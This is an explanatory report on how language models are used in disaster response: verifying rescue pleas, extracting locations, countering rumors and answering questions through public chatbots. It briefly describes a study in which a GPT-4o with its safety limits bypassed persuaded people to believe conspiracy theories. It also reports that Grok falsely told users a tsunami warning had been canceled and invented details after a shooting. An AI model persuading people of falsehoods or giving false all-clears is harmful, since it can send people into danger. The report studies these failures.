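An overloaded office that pastes each post into a chatbot and asks whether it is true could be misled by how well the post is written. Suppose a stranger three states away, looking for views, posts, "We are trapped upstairs at 48 Mill Road, Millbrook. Two adults and a baby, water rising fast, front steps gone. Please send a boat." A resident of the flooded area, typing with wet hands, posts, "mil rd nr feed store watr in hous mom cant do stairs pls."

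A model that scores posts on detail, spelling and consistency will rank the false post above the true one, which has no house number or town. The false post contains nearly everything that Molek and colleagues found missing from most real requests.

A better prompt or a stronger model cannot fully solve this. Suppose a real family wrote the first post at nine in the evening, and a stranger copied it word for word at three in the morning, after the rescue. A program that sees only text must give both posts the same score, although only the first was current when it was posted. Text can still lower confidence in a post, for example if it contradicts itself or repeats a known hoax. But these signs can mislead, because a careful liar avoids such slips and a frightened resident may make them.

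A related idea is to screen out machine-written posts. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested this on 12,000 texts from nine disasters, made up of 3,000 human posts and three versions of each: the same post with only its spelling and grammar corrected, a new post that a language model wrote from the same facts, and an emotional rewrite of that new post. The study ran three kinds of detector on these texts. The first was a classifier trained on social media, the second measured how predictable the wording was to a language model, and the third was a language model that judged whether a human or an AI had written the post.

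Zhou and Zhan scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written post a higher "machine" score than a random human-written one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Apart from the social media classifier, they tested fourteen combinations of method and model, which scored between 0.402 and 0.517. When they set the detectors to raise few false alarms, the best of the fourteen caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones. The social media classifier, at its normal setting, flagged 39.0% of the machine-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

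Retraining that classifier on disaster posts raised its AUROC to 0.817, but much of the gain came from superficial traces in the data. The researchers' data cleaning left a stray "RT" (the mark of a retweet) in 10.8% of the machine posts and none of the human ones. A simple program using seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, was better than the retrained classifier at telling original human posts from factual machine ones (0.784 against 0.733). When the researchers removed these traces, the classifier's score on that comparison fell to 0.594.

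The judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one small model wrote all the machine posts, so a current frontier model might do better. But the human posts averaged only 15 words, which leaves little style to detect. More importantly, even a perfect detector would not show whether a post is true, since a person can write a false plea without a chatbot and a trapped resident may use one to translate a true plea. Zhou and Zhan therefore advise against using such detectors as gatekeepers and recommend corroborating the claims instead.

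Another approach is to give the model outside information to compare the post with. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) applied it to a collection of more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, each post along with US Geological Survey estimates of the shaking, the number of people exposed and the likely deaths and losses. The model rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the results of three runs at different levels of randomness.

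They then sorted posts into four groups, by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a report on each. A plausible post with low confidence might be worth a quick check. An implausible post with high confidence might be a rumor, or it might describe something unusual that the estimates had missed. Their example is the tower in Bangkok that collapsed in March 2025 after an earthquake in Myanmar, while the rest of the city suffered little structural damage. A model working from regional estimates might well have rated a true report of the collapse as implausible.

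The evaluation did not test whether the ratings were right. One thing it measured was how far they varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of posts with rating k. Entropy is zero if every post gets the same rating and reaches 2.32 bits if the five ratings are equally common. The six earthquakes scored between 0.89 and 1.82. This shows that the model did not treat all posts alike, but a program that picked ratings at random would score close to 2.32. Many confidence ratings also sat at 100, and the researchers themselves put this down to the known overconfidence of language models.

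Douglas and colleagues state that their method is not a fact-checking tool. It would probably have done little to separate true pleas for help from false ones after the Noto earthquake, since both described the kind of damage a strong earthquake does to houses. Its damage estimates are also fixed for each event, so they cannot show whether a trapped person has since got out.

### From a post to a place on the map

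Models have a clearer advantage in reading locations. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017 and overloaded 911, stranded residents posted their addresses on Facebook and Twitter. Finding these posts is easier than turning the addresses into locations a crew can drive to. Zhou and Zhan cite VictimFinder, a BERT-based program that identified Harvey rescue requests with an F1 score of 0.919.

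GovTech's *How ChatGPT Could Help First Responders During a Disaster* describes how Yingjie Hu and colleagues at the University at Buffalo used GPT models to extract locations from disaster tweets. Older tools mark names word by word and might return only "Grant" from "1280 Grant Street, Cypress, Texas 77249." Hu's team gave the models 22 example tweets from Hurricane Harvey covering 11 kinds of location description, including road intersections and highway exits. With these examples, the models performed much better than both the older tools and the same models without examples. Hu noted that handling false posts might require a separate software component.

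A post may also name places where nothing has happened. Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, give the example of a tweet about a deadly fire in the Greek town of Mati that had hashtags for Athens and Greece, though only Mati had burned. They fine-tuned language models to extract just the affected places and reached an F1 of 0.74. If precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the places returned would be wrong and the model would miss about a quarter of the affected places. The F1 for extracting the damage itself was 0.69.

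When a language model extracts an address from a post, it should copy the address exactly as written and leave the search to a map or address register. A model that adds "Millbrook" to "Mill Road" is guessing, and the dispatcher may mistake the guess for a fact. If the register returns three Mill Roads, the dispatcher should see all three. If it returns none, the address may be invented, as in Suzu, or misspelled, as in "mil rd", so it is better to ask the sender than to delete the post.

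Where a post comes from is separate evidence. Nine Japanese organizations, including Fujitsu, NEC and the University of Tokyo, set out to build a checking system that also collects who posted a text or image and from where, according to Jiji Press' *1 Year On*. They aimed to finish by March 2026. This information could have exposed many of the copied Noto pleas. It could also make a genuine plea look false, for example when a daughter in Tokyo posts her parents' address because their phone is dead.

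### What a model can add

Verifying a report by phone takes about fifteen minutes, so the most obvious way to save time is to check each plea only once. A model can group the forty copies of the Mill Road post even if people have reworded or translated them. It should show the time of the earliest copy it can find, which is the best available clue to whether the plea is out of date. It should also list details that appear in only some copies, and count the reports in the group that seem to come from separate witnesses. A busy officer who sees only "40 posts" could mistake repetition for confirmation.

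A model can also show what a report leaves unclear. For the garbled plea, it might list the time of posting, the street (Mill Road, near a feed store) and one person who cannot climb stairs, and mark the town and the current situation as unknown. With access to the dispatch system, it could add that a caller reported a flooded house on Mill Road twenty minutes earlier, and leave the dispatcher to decide whether it is the same house. It can search for posts that dispute the plea, as D-SUMM did, and show them beside it.

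The model can then draft questions that would settle most of these doubts: "Which town are you in, and what is the house number? Is anyone still inside?" NICT and its partners already question residents on a larger scale with SOCDA, a chatbot on the Japanese messaging service LINE that asks about damage and helps people find shelters. Torisawa reports that 120 municipalities were using a commercial service based on it by December 2023. He adds that an agency can limit registration to reporters it trusts, such as volunteer firefighters, which should make the answers more reliable than posts from strangers. His slides give no figures for the answers' accuracy.

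None of these studies timed an officer checking reports with and without a model's help, so it is unknown how much time a model saves. The question also has to reach the original sender, but if the plea was copied, it goes to whoever copied it. If nobody replies, the dispatcher still can't tell whether the plea was false, because the sender's phone may have died.

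## Rumors and how people use them

A false request for a rescue boat wastes one crew's trip, but a rumor that the dam above Millbrook is about to fail can empty the town. Most of the people who repeat the rumor are trying to work out whether to leave, and are neither lying nor foolish.

A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain event, and it may prove true or false. Misinformation is false, whether or not the people spreading it know that. Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads in order to deceive. An official can call a claim a rumor knowing only that nobody has confirmed it. The official has to know that the claim is false to call it misinformation, and also that somebody is spreading it to deceive to call it disinformation.

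One story can move through all of these within an hour. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced an example from the evening of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrongly guessed that the child was a girl who had been running the marathon. Minutes after that, another user deliberately added a fake picture of her. Many of the people who then shared the picture probably believed it.

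In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) explain why their team at the University of Washington went back to the word "rumor" after several years of tracking "misinformation" about elections. They found the newer terms cumbersome and sometimes wrong. Officials who label a claim false also lose credibility if it turns out to be true, and calling it a rumor lets them respond without taking that risk.

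### Rumor as improvised news

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani (1966), in *Improvised News*, studied how people caught in a crisis arrive at a working idea of what is going on. If official news is late or missing, they piece together their own from what they see, hear and guess. Spiro and Starbird build on this account and on an older "basic law of rumor" from the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman (1946):

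strength of a rumor ∝ its importance to the listener × the ambiguity of the evidence

Because importance and ambiguity multiply, a rumor fades if either one falls close to zero. An agency cannot make a flood unimportant to the people in it, but it can reduce the ambiguity by publishing what it knows.

In the spring of 1954, people in Bellingham, Washington, found small pits in their car windshields. People in neighboring towns looked and found them too, and within a week so did people around Seattle, 90 miles away. Many blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Spiro and Starbird explain that drivers were noticing dings they had previously overlooked. The rumor collapsed once scientists and local authorities rejected the main theories, apparently because people trusted these sources.

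Nearly every report in that episode was true. A program that checked each one ("my windshield has pits in it") would have confirmed nearly all of them without testing the fallout theory. In a 2026 keynote, summarized in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* (Pistorius, 2026), Starbird said that people are misled by "faulty frames" as well as by bad facts. A frame is an explanation that people already hold and fit new evidence into. Based on American election rumors from 2020 and 2022, *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "manipulated sensemaking" for disinformation that exploits this process.

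The theory explains some rumors, such as people's guesses about a dam, but not others, such as the pleas for help that accounts copied after the Noto earthquake, probably for advertising money.

### Does the crowd correct itself?

*Twitter under crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) analyzed 4,727,524 tweets from four days after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in February 2010. The researchers picked seven claims that reliable sources later confirmed and seven that proved false, most with about 1,000 tweets or more. They sorted the tweets about each claim by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it. About 95% of the tweets on the true claims affirmed them and hardly any denied them, while about half the tweets on the false claims were denials. The researchers concluded that a program might detect false rumors by how much people dispute them, an idea D-SUMM later applied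 to rescue requests.

One of the true claims was that a tsunami had struck the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete recall in a later paper, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, that Twitter users reported it quickly while the authorities at first ignored it. The tsunami was one of the most devastating parts of the disaster.

Starbird and colleagues tested the idea that crowds correct themselves, using about 10.6 million tweets from the week of the Boston bombing. They chose three false rumors and sorted the tweets about each in much the same way.

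| Rumor | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| The US government staged or carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| A missing student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

In Chile the ratio was about 1 to 1. In Boston, corrections usually came after the rumor, and for the first two rumors they faded while the false claim kept circulating. People who corrected the second rumor were mostly talking among themselves about how silly it was.

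Differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Starbird and colleagues found the first rumor by searching for tweets with both "girl" and "running", which misses replies such as "that photo is fake". Both teams also picked their rumors by hand. But even a large undercount of the Boston corrections would leave a wide gap. A detector that relies on people expressing doubt would have worked in Chile but would have flagged the Boston rumors late or not at all.

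The missing student had died weeks before the bombing, but his family was still searching for him. Tweets accusing him went from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 after users wrongly claimed that police had named him over the radio. Corrections were already overtaking the accusations when the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects just before 6:40 that morning. The rumor was largely over within a few hours.

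### What one official denial can do

Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, looked more closely at official accounts in two cases. During a hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014, a radio host reported that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. The officers were actually on a prearranged tour of a mosque. Of 1,279 tweets about the rumor, 38% affirmed it and 57% denied it. Almost all the affirming tweets came in the first hour and 20 minutes, and most traced back to five accounts. Then the federal police posted one denial. Tweets about the rumor rose to one a second, all of them denials and 90% copies of the police tweet.

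The second case began when flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet plane bound for Mexico in January 2015. More than 27,000 tweets followed. It was a Saturday and nobody on the airline's communications team was on duty, but one employee noticed the rumor from home after about 20 minutes. The airline was nearly certain that the code was an error, but security rules prevented it from calling the plane during its descent. Staff decided to deny the hijacking based on what one of them called "almost confirmed information" and got confirmation five minutes later. The chatter dropped quickly.

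After gas tanks exploded near Tokyo in the March 2011 earthquake, people warned each other of chemically contaminated rain. According to *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, somebody tweeted a clear correction within 90 minutes, but the rumor spread more widely. About 21 hours after the first rumor tweet, Urayasu's city hall denied the claim on its website and to its roughly 15,000 Twitter followers. The rumor disappeared soon afterward.

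This does not prove that the denials stopped the rumors. Rumors also die out on their own, especially once the plane has landed, and researchers cannot rerun the siege without the police tweet. The sudden burst of copies in Sydney is the best evidence that the denial mattered. Andrews and colleagues also studied two denials that were true and came from organizations that people believed about their own affairs, and they limit their conclusion to such cases, according to the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016).

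### The rumors after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene hit Florida on September 26, 2024, and moved north into the Appalachian Mountains, where it cut off power and cell phone service. By mid-October the death toll was at least 246. On October 4, FEMA (2024) announced a web page of rumors and replies. It replied "This is false" to rumors that the agency had run out of money, gave survivors only $750, asked for cash while turning volunteers away, confiscated donated goods, and had spent disaster funds on the border or abroad.

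FEMA has put up rumor-control pages for several storms since Sandy in 2012, but it rarely does so. Michigan Public (2024) found that only four of the hundreds of major disasters declared since the pandemic began had their own page. People in a valley without phone service also can't open a web page, although relatives elsewhere can read it and pass the information on.

Officials feared above all that survivors would not apply for aid. North Carolina's governor said nobody may ever know how many chose not to because of bad information. Other harms are easier to see. Yeung and Clark-Ginsberg (2024), in *The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge*, report that police and agencies spent scarce time on conspiracy theories, including one that crews had bulldozed land to hide bodies, and that morale suffered.

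The most disruptive rumor reached the agencies through their own staff. On October 12, a customer at a gas station threatened FEMA workers. The attendant told soldiers, who called the sheriff, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Rutherford County man arrested for FEMA threats*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes a US Forest Service official's message saying that the National Guard had met two trucks of armed militia who said they were "out hunting FEMA". FEMA changed its operations and suspended door-to-door visits. The sheriff's office then found that one man had acted alone and charged him with a misdemeanor. The Los Angeles Times' *FEMA resumes door-to-door visits in North Carolina after threats tied to disinformation* (2024) reports that staff were back in the field on Monday.

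The threat was real but there was no militia, so a checker that could only label the message "true" or "false" would have misinformed FEMA either way.

### AI-made images and video

On July 29, 2025, an earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami alerts around the ocean. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) describes how AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes. Many drew millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers responded, and Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been canceled. Beaty lists similar fakes from Hurricane Helene, the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and the Texas floods that July.

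View counts measure exposure to a video, not how many viewers lived on a threatened coast, believed it and acted differently because of it. The harm also depends on where a false message sends people. During a real alert, a fake video of a giant wave may send them uphill, where they should be going, whereas a false all-clear sends them back to the beach. Beaty also worries that people who know fakes exist will dismiss a genuine video of the sea coming in. That could be the worse harm, and it would not show up in view counts.

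*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o with its safety limits bypassed argued for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others. Belief rose in the first group. Researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted its claims point by point. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, which implies that the first conversation had raised it by about 13. Belief shifted by at least 40 points in 16% of participants when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

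The results on corrections are encouraging, but every misled participant received one immediately. Someone who scrolls past a post about a fake wave will usually not see a correction.

### Models that look for rumors and answer them

*Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. It used Reddit posts, 911 in all, about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles fires, which earlier researchers had labeled as false information. GPT-5.1 read each post's text, pictures, video frames and linked pages, searched the web for evidence, and listed the false claims. In a second pass, it removed any entry that its evidence did not support. It extracted 1,471 claims. Three people checked 600 of them and agreed that 98% of the hurricane claims and 99% of the fire claims in that sample were false.

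Those figures are weak evidence of how well the model would perform in a live disaster. Every post in the test already carried a "false" label, so the model had few true rumors that it could wrongly call false. The searches also took place at least ten months after the events, when the model could find fact-checks that did not exist while people were posting. Yao and colleagues note that they could not measure how many false claims the model missed.

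The base rate matters here, as it does in filtering. In the hurricane collection, 694 of 12,301 posts, or 5.6%, were labeled "false". Suppose a model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 625 false posts and 232 others, so if it corrected every post it flagged, more than a quarter of the corrections would go to people whose posts were not false.

Yao and colleagues also asked which false claims deserve attention first, and rated each on how believable it was and how much harm it would do if people believed it. The claim that Disney World had flooded was believable but mostly harmless, while the claim that FEMA's $750 was a loan could discourage people from applying. Given examples of human ratings, GPT-5.1 matched the human raters on both ratings for about two thirds of the claims. Older classifiers did so for about a third of the hurricane claims at best,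 though they had few examples to learn from. GPT-5.1 did well on believability (91%) and less well on harm (72%), but the three human raters were themselves unanimous on harm only about four times in five.

Rumor detectors also have to distinguish people who spread a rumor from people who fight it. *Divergent Emotional Patterns in Disinformation on Social Media?* (2025), a study of the floods in Valencia, Spain, uses an instruction with separate categories for the two. One example claims that officials are hiding 800 bodies found in a parking lot, and another tells readers not to believe it. Both name the place, Bonaire, so a filter searching for that word would flag both.

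Other researchers have tested whether talking with a model can change people's beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment run about a week after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Of the 789 participants, 472 held a conspiracy belief about the shooting. Some of them discussed it with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for at least five rounds, while a comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated. As the title indicates, the conversations reduced belief, and the study is useful because the facts were still coming out. But the participants had agreed to take a survey and had time for a long exchange. Joseph Uscinski, who studies conspiracy theories at the University of Miami, said in Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* that anxious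 people in the middle of a disaster may be harder to persuade and may have no time or means to consult a chatbot, but he thought it was worth trying.

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated statements on topics such as inflation and then saw other people's ratings. In one condition, these included a bot's ratings. The bot always gave the correct answer because the researchers had supplied it. The experiment tests whether a model can pass on a known truth, but in the first hours of a disaster, little is known for certain.

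### Should models correct rumors automatically?

Two of the cases above cast doubt on the simple argument that rumors are false claims, models can spot false claims, and models should therefore correct rumors as they appear.

Both premises fail for the Chilean tsunami. The first fails because the rumor was true. The second fails because a model like the one Yao and colleagues built looks for evidence in government reports, established news and fact-checks, and official sources did not acknowledge a tsunami in the first hours after the earthquake. A cautious reading of those sources would have counted against the people who were watching the water come in. A better model would read the same sources more carefully, but it could not read a report that nobody had written yet. An automatic reply of "there are no confirmed reports of a tsunami" would have been accurate, but it could have led to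 deaths.

The crowd's reaction, which was overwhelmingly affirmative, would have been a better guide in Chile. In Boston it would have convicted a dead student.

The rumor that FEMA gives survivors only $750 is false, and a current model could establish that in seconds. But simply correcting it would not be enough, because the $750 was real. It was an early payment for food, medicine and other essentials, called Serious Needs Assistance, which people could receive while FEMA was still assessing what else they qualified for. Someone who had received $750 and heard nothing more would reasonably conclude that this was all. The rumor suggests that survivors needed a clearer explanation, and possibly faster decisions. FEMA's reply on its page explained the payment and gave a phone number, which is much more useful than the words "This is false" above it.

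An automatic correction can hide such a need from the agency. Suppose people in Millbrook post that the school shelter is turning families away. The county's list shows the shelter as open with 80 free beds, so a model replies that the claim is false. But a volunteer at the door has been refusing anyone with a dog. The model has contradicted people who were there, and the shelter manager still doesn't know that families are being turned away.

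Some proposals for detection would make this worse. In a review described by Inside Climate News, Nadejda Komendantova and Dmitry Erokhin of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria suggest that a spike in negative posts on a subject might reveal a wave of false claims. The spike might equally come from people reporting a real problem, such as water trucks that have not arrived.

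A more useful job for a model is to group the versions of a rumor, identify the question behind them ("will there be more money after the $750?"), and show the public information officer whether the agency has answered it. Spiro and Starbird's framework can then help the officer decide whether to respond. It rates how likely a rumor is to spread, based on the uncertainty around it, its emotional pull, how easily people can add evidence, and other features. They warn that answering a rumor that is about to die out can draw attention to it. They first built the framework for their own research and later adapted it for election officials. It does not measure harm, so an emergency manager would have to judge that separately.

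### When a fast answer is worth the risk

The best argument against this caution is that waiting also does harm. Beaty cites a finding that viral posts often get half their engagement in under two hours. Urayasu took 21 hours to issue its denial, while WestJet issued one in about half an hour, before anyone was sure. If a model can be right 95% of the time within a minute, an agency that insists on certainty may leave more people misinformed than one that accepts a few mistakes.

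Whether that holds depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a rumor is false, B the good done by denying a false rumor now instead of later, and C the harm done by denying a true one. An immediate denial is worth it on average if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

If denying a true rumor does as much harm as promptly denying a false one does good, a denial is justified when the rumor is more likely false than true. If the harm is 99 times the good, the agency needs to be more than 99% sure the rumor is false. WestJet's position was close to the first case, because a wrong denial would have misled the public for five minutes about a plane they could do nothing for. With the tsunami, the people reading the denial were on the beach. An overall accuracy of 95% does not show whether a denial is justified, because the errors are likely to cluster in true reports that no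 official source has confirmed yet, where C is largest.

Officials can sometimes act on a rumor before they know whether it is true. FEMA suspended its visits because of a report that was half wrong, which delayed them by a weekend at most. An information officer can immediately post that people are reporting a rising sea at Iloca, that nobody has confirmed it, and that anyone near the shore should go uphill. The officer does not have to withdraw that message if the rumor proves false.

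After the hijacking scare, WestJet added to its stock of prewritten tweets that staff can send without a manager's approval. A model could reasonably choose and post such texts by itself when a rumor is about the agency's own conduct, such as whether it is seizing donations, because the agency already knows the answer. The model should still forward the complaints to whoever runs the donation site, in case someone there is seizing donations despite the agency's denial.

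## Answering the public's questions and issuing warnings

When the river rises at Millbrook, a resident of Mill Road mainly wants to know whether to leave. "The river is at 14 feet and rising" is information, but the resident still has to work out what it means for the house. "Never drive through floodwater" is advice that applies to anyone on any day. "The sheriff orders everyone on Mill Road to leave now" is an official warning. Only an authority can issue one, and it applies to particular people until it expires or the authority lifts it.

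A language model can write flood safety advice, river levels and evacuation orders equally well, but it needs different sources to get each right. Advice about floodwater hardly changes from year to year, so a model can usually give it from its training or from a leaflet. A river level is out of date within the hour. An evacuation order can begin or end while someone is typing the question, and only the authority's current record shows whether one is in force.

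A chatbot also reaches only the people who ask it something. Flash floods that rose in the early hours of July 4, 2025, killed more than 130 people in and around Kerr County, Texas (CU Boulder, *In the wake of Texas floods, how do emergency alerts work*, 2025). Few people consult a chatbot at that hour, so an alert has to wake them.

### What a warning has to contain

Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, says a good alert gives the source, hazard, location, consequences, protective action and time, according to Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech*. Authorities often leave some of these out. Sutton told Whole Community News (2024) that wireless emergency alerts, which authorities send to phones in a chosen area, frequently name no source, so people may take them for spam. She added that describing the hazard gives people a reason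 for the instruction and makes them trust the alert more.

People who receive a warning seldom act at once. They first try to find out whether it is real, whether it applies to them and what others are doing, which researchers call "milling". This is reasonable, since leaving home is disruptive and some alerts are mistakes, but it takes time. A complete message answers most of these questions in advance. A 2019 study by Sutton and Erica Kuligowski, summarized in *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025), combined a research review with the views of 17 experts. It concluded that a short warning should attract attention, be easy to understand, come from a source people know and trust, avoid ambiguity, and state clearly what to do so that people spend less time looking for more information.

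Many people now do this checking by asking a chatbot, whose answer therefore arrives just as they are deciding whether to go.

Space is tight as well. Wireless alerts in the United States could hold only 90 characters until May 2019, when regulators raised the limit to 360, as Doermann (2019), in *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies*, explains. Officials still write both lengths, along with broadcast messages and social media posts. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, show what can go wrong with an alert from a simulated county, where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. It tells "all persons in ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". ERZ appears to mean the emergency zone, and SIP means shelter in place. A plain version fits easily:

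> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a toxic gas, north of Highway 54 and west of I-49. Breathing it can kill you. If you are in this area, go indoors now. Close doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. Do not drive away. Stay inside until we send an all-clear. 8:15 a.m.

Writing those 330 or so characters takes a few calm minutes, which an official starting from scratch during a train fire does not have.

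FEMA funded a remedy that doesn't use a language model. *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025), a news report on the website of US Rep. Kevin Mullin, describes how the agency hired Sutton's team in 2021 to build the Message Design Dashboard, which guides the writer through a series of prompts. The wording comes from *The Warning Lexicon*, a collection of tested content for 48 hazards with 112 protective action statements. Officials choose and fill in sentences that experts have already reviewed.

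### Cal Fire's chatbot

In May 2025 the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) put a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on its website. Governor Newsom's office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Citibot built the chatbot, which uses retrieval to compose its answers from Cal Fire's website and the agency's preparedness site.

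Reporters at CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, tested Cal Fire's chatbot over the following weeks, and LAist published their findings in *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*. The chatbot correctly answered questions about which fires were burning and basic questions about the agency. Its other answers depended on the wording of the question. "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of items. When the reporters asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", the chatbot either sent them to the preparedness site or replied that it was not sure which items they needed. Two of those terms appear on the preparedness site.

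They also asked whether crews had contained the Ranch Fire, which covered 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County. Containment is the share of a fire's edge where crews have a line they expect to hold. The chatbot said the fire was 50% contained as of June 10 and called this the "latest" update, but the figure was six days old and containment had since reached 85%. This error would have made a resident more cautious than necessary, but the same delay would have made the resident less cautious if the fire had broken through its lines during those six days.

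The chatbot could not tell users about evacuation orders. When the reporters asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes replied that it did not know. The reporters write that none of its answers were incorrect, but it told them Cal Fire had no job openings when the state's job site listed two.

Before the launch, Issac Sanchez, a deputy chief of communications at Cal Fire, and a team of about four people tested the chatbot with questions they expected from the public. Staff who work with fire all day probably write "evacuation kit", and a small group of them could easily miss that residents write "go bag". Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, recommends that members of the public try a system before launch. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, recommends that agencies set performance criteria before they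 choose a vendor, ideally with an independent party writing the benchmarks. Cal Fire did much of this work after the launch, by reading users' questions and correcting the answers.

Sanchez agreed that the chatbot should handle questions about evacuations. He told the reporters that if a fire had no orders, the chatbot should reply that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident." That reply is only safe if the chatbot has a complete, current list of orders. If the list is six days old, or the sheriff's order has not reached Cal Fire's website yet, the chatbot could falsely reassure people who have been told to leave. A chatbot that replies "I can't see evacuation orders, check with the sheriff" is less impressive but much less likely to keep someone at home who should leave.

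The agency's public advice now resembles the second answer. In an undated Instagram post, CAL FIRE invites people to ask the chatbot about active fires and preparation but tells them to follow their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. By September 2026, the CAL FIRE home page showed a table of active fires and their containment, and a map with a layer for evacuation orders and warnings. A chatbot that reads this table directly should not be six days behind, and one that links to the map can help with evacuations without writing its own text about them. That same month, the state also opened a general assistant for state services (Garcia, 2026, *California launches ‘Ask CA’ AI tool to help residents access government services*).

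### Grok and the tsunami warning

Unlike Cal Fire's chatbot, which could draw only on the agency's own pages, Grok, the chatbot on X that told users the July 2025 tsunami alerts were over, had no such limit. *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a San Francisco news report reprinted in The Star, gives the times for Hawaii. Authorities issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. That evening, Grok wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled it at 3:23 p.m. because the data showed no significant waves, and concluded, "Hawaii is safe." The waves had not yet reached the islands at 3:23. The center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 p.m., then downgraded it to an advisory.

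Four minutes after posting the false cancellation, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Two neighbors asking the same question could have received opposite answers, each attributed to an official agency.

The danger passed without major damage, and nobody has shown that anyone turned back because of Grok. But Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* reports that people on Oahu were trying to leave amid gridlocked traffic and a good deal of confusion. Someone stuck in that traffic with children would have welcomed a message that the warning was over and found it easy to believe.

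Users also complained about the AI overviews that Google puts above its search results. One critic called an overview "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make an overview appear, so other people may not have seen it. Google's spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly from new web content and now shows an alert to people searching about the tsunami.

Grok has given inaccurate and contradictory answers in other emergencies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok's fact-checks were often inaccurate and conflicted with each other. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified people and invented details, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025).

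A false all-clear can send people back to the beach, so an agency's chatbot should pass on a cancellation only when it has the authority's own notice for that place and warning, with the time of issue. Beaty wants authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning, with digitally signed content and consistent branding. A signature would help people recognize a real cancellation, and a program could check it before passing the cancellation on.

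### One evacuation question

These failures suggest measuring a public chatbot on accuracy, currency (whether the answer reflects the latest record), consistency across wordings and languages, and whether it refers people to someone else when it should. Suppose that at 9:15 p.m. Millbrook County tells residents of Mill Road to get ready to leave. At 10:00 the sheriff orders everyone out. At 10:10 a resident types "do i have to leave mill rd".

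| Measure | What a tester checks | A failing answer at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the answer match the order for that address? | "Move to an upper floor and wait for help." |
| Currency | Does it use the 10:00 record? | "Get ready to leave." This was right until 10:00. |
| Consistency | Do other wordings and languages bring the same answer? | "Is my street evacuated?" brings the order, and "do i have to leave" brings a packing list. |
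| Referral | Does it send the person on when the record cannot settle the question? | "There are no evacuations", given while the link to the county's records is down. |

Out-of-date information can affect a lot of people quickly. If the chatbot copies the county's page once an hour and the sheriff's order comes at a random moment in that hour, the copy stays out of date for 30 minutes on average. If 20 people a minute ask about Mill Road, about 600 get the old instruction. Copying the page every minute reduces that number to about 10. This requires a more frequent connection to the county's records but not a better language model.

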